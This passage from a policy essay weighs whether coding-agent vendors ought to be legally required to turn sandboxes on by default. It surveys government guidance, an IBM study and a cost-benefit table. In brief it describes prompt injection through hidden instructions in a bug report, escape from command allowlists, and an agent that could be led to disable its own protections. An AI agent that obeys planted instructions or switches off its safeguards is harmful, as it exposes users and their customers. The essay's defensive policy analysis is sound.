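The clearest official statement about defaults, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, is older than today's coding agents. The American cyber agency CISA published it in April 2023 with other American agencies and counterparts in six countries. The agencies asked software makers to ship products with the important protections already on, and to replace "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of making it less safe. OpenAI's page on Codex is close to a loosening guide, and labels network access as an elevated risk. Anthropic's page on the Claude Code sandbox is mostly a hardening guide, because the reader starts without the protection and has to build it up.

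In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to limit and monitor what they can reach. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February. It cannot fine anyone for ignoring its guidance, but a court may treat published guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, also from January 2026, is mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and data, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and train the agent's users. This advice is practical for a bank with a technology department but hard for the eight-person ferry firm to follow, because the firm can limit only what its vendor lets it limit.

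In February 2026 the Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability platform warned that some installations of the agent OpenClaw were at high risk because of default or unsuitable settings. It told organisations running OpenClaw to check whether their installations were exposed to the internet and to strengthen logins and access controls. In March China's national computer emergency response team advised isolating OpenClaw, for example in a container. Both notices left it to whoever ran the software to secure it, even though the February one had identified default settings as a source of the risk.

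The White House has taken a voluntary approach. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for internal controls at six AI companies were due by 31 January 2027, under an accord signed with President Trump in September. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the six, but Cursor's maker and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, are not. The term "internal controls" suggests rules for how a company runs itself, so the standards may not cover the settings customers receive.

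In a May 2026 paper, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM say they want the research community to stop telling developers to be secure and instead supply hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple request. The team had tested two commercial agent systems in 2025. The makers of one, a platform for building and trying out agents, had imposed few restrictions because they assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. The testers gained control of the environment where the agents ran. It could contact any outside address and still held data from earlier sessions. The researchers conclude that agents' weaknesses "have surpassed the expertise of typical developers and users alike".

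The AI Now Institute advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to let any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data. This may be sound advice for a power company, but for most programmers it would nearly amount to a ban on such agents, since almost every project contains code from strangers.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Main duty | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
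| Joint guidance from cyber agencies | Software makers | Ship protections switched on | No |
| NIST's agent work | Developers and deployers | Follow any standards that result | No |
| Singapore's framework | Deployers | Limit access; name the points where people approve | No |
| Chinese notices on OpenClaw | People and organisations running it | Reduce exposure; isolate the agent | Issued as warnings |
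| White House accord | Six AI companies | Meet minimum internal controls | No |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Researchers and toolmakers | Supply ready-made sandboxes | No |
| AI Now Institute | Safety-critical organisations | Keep agents that run code away from untrusted data | No |

Of these proposals, only the 2023 guidance asks vendors directly to change what a new user gets.

### Safe defaults other than a sandbox

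Several other defaults would reduce the harm from a malicious configuration file in ways a sandbox does not.

A tool can deny everything the user has not allowed. This works well for folders and network addresses, because the operating system can check them, but badly for the text of commands. The IBM team took over one target's server by having a permitted command start another program, much as OX Security got past Flowise's checks. Microsoft calls its own rules for approving terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A law that required vendors to "deny by default" without saying what they must deny could produce long lists of commands that add little safety.

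Requiring separate consent for each helper program would close the gap that Claude Code's sandbox leaves, but only if the consent prompt appears. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes Gemini CLI's trust prompt as disabled by default, although Adversa AI encountered it in May 2026. Either the testers had turned it on or Google's default has changed.

Vendors could also require signed configuration files. A signature lets the tool check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. This requirement would have exposed both the AGENTS.md that NVIDIA's package wrote and the one in the Downloads folder, because nobody on the user's side had signed either. It would not have caught the outsider's sentence that Tom accepted into the ferry firm's instructions, because the firm would have signed the file with that sentence in it. Every team would also have to manage signing keys, and many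 small teams would probably sign whatever the tool presented to them.

Logging helps establish who did what after an incident, though it prevents nothing by itself. Eykholt and colleagues found that agents' internal steps were not always recorded. The existing monitoring also missed their attack, because the commands came from a trusted machine inside the company. Codex can send a record of approvals and actions to a company's own monitoring system, but OpenAI leaves this off by default. That default is reasonable for a private user whose work contains secrets, but a firm that never changes it will have no central record when something goes wrong.

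### Whether fewer questions make people safer

A sandbox can replace many of an agent's permission prompts, because a command that can't reach anything important can run without asking the user. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use.

People stop reading approval requests when a tool makes too many of them, which Anthropic's documentation calls prompt fatigue. The AI Now Institute also cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. It adds that people without security training would not recognise the signs of an attack even if they did read the request. The developers of one agent that the IBM team tested said that a person who tagged a bug report for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did. But the testers had hidden instructions in the report that the agent could read and the person could not see.

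Anthropic's figure is evidence of convenience and only indirect evidence of safety. It measures how many questions users are asked, not whether they read the remaining ones more carefully or whether the sandbox stopped any attacks. Anthropic also sells the product, and its staff may not work the way its customers do. Even so, the finding weakens the usual complaint that protection must slow people down.

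A poorly designed sandbox can lead users to turn it off, which removes its benefit. The blogger DeepakNess turned off the sandbox in an early version of Google's Antigravity because it kept asking him to run the same repair command. His case is little evidence of how many others did the same.

### The case for a mandate

The best argument for a legal duty is that a sandbox protects many people who are not the vendor's customers. The ferry firm's passengers didn't choose an agent and can't reward a vendor for making a safer one. Vendors compete for programmers, who notice right away when a sandbox makes a command fail but may never learn that it prevented a leak. Customers have been slow to adopt optional cloud protections, which suggests that many people would not turn on a sandbox that was off by default.

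The duty also looks feasible. OpenAI's Codex and Cursor already sandbox by default, and Codex does so on Windows, Mac and Linux. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its own staff to keep Codex in a sandbox and blocks open-ended network access. OpenAI depends on fast programming and can work this way, so the burden is probably bearable for many other companies.

One argument against a mandate is that vendors may adopt safe defaults without one. Cursor has already changed its default, GitHub has built a sandbox, and other vendors may follow before a legislature could act. But Anthropic has offered a sandbox since 2025 and still leaves it off by default, so waiting for vendors to act leaves some users unprotected.

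Vendors also have legitimate reasons to leave sandboxing off by default. Docker, a common program for running software in containers, does not work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database connections also fail there, as do some ways of sharing code from a Mac. If Ines needs the agent to test changes against a practice copy of the booking database, she has to let some commands run outside the sandbox. Copilot's sandbox needs recent versions of Windows. A sandboxing rule with no exceptions would make agents useless for much ordinary work.

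A rule could require vendors to offer a sandbox, to turn it on by default, or to prevent users from turning it off. These requirements would have very different effects. In an invented example, a tool has 10,000 users, and a sandbox saves each user it protects an average of $40 a year in losses. Using it costs 8,000 of the users $10 each a year in lost time. It costs the other 2,000 users $300 each, because they depend on programs that don't work inside it.

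| Rule | Users protected | Losses prevented | Cost to users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off until the user switches it on; 1,500 do | 1,500 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| On until the user switches it off; 3,000 do | 7,000 | $280,000 | $70,000 | $210,000 |
| Always on | 10,000 | $400,000 | $680,000 | −$280,000 |

The 3,000 people who turn off the sandbox in the second row include all 2,000 whose programs don't work in it. With these numbers, the default is better than the optional sandbox unless more than 8,500 people turn it off. The fact that some users will turn off the protection is therefore a good reason not to expect too much from a default, but a weak reason to oppose one. It is a much stronger objection to a mandatory sandbox, because the 2,000 people whose programs don't work would be unable to leave.

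Cursor's least restrictive mode turns off both the sandbox and the review of commands, so someone who only wanted to get one program working may lose both protections. Visual Studio Code controls the two separately, so an agent that runs commands without asking for approval can still be sandboxed. A mandate could require separate controls, as well as a person's approval before an agent leaves the sandbox.

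Any mandate would be harder to apply to open-source projects. OpenClaw offers a sandbox, but its main session runs outside it by default, with all the access of the person who installed it. Eykholt and colleagues warn that a hostile message could in theory lead the agent to rewrite its own settings and disable its protections. They also found its many overlapping permission lists hard to understand, so users who try to make it safer may make mistakes. A law could require the project to change its default, but anyone could publish a copy without the change, and volunteers might stop working on the project. A duty on companies that sell agents, including open-source ones such as Codex, would be much easier to enforce, but it would not protect most people who run OpenClaw at home.

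Rules also become outdated. During 2026, Cursor dropped the mode in which it asked the user about every command, made a classifier part of its default, and added a way to stop the agent from reading files outside the project. A law written that January requiring agents to ask before each command would have forbidden the new default, which may well be safer. California's password rule has lasted because it specifies a result that an inspector can check.

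A rule for agents could do the same by stating what a project's files must not be able to cause without the user's specific agreement, such as reading private files elsewhere on the computer or contacting an unknown address. An inspector could install the agent, open a harmless test project and accept the prompt as a hurried user would. The project's settings would start a helper program that tried to do both, so the result would not depend on the model's behavior, which can vary between runs. Claude Code would probably fail the test as long as it ran such programs outside its sandbox, even if Anthropic switched the sandbox on for everyone.
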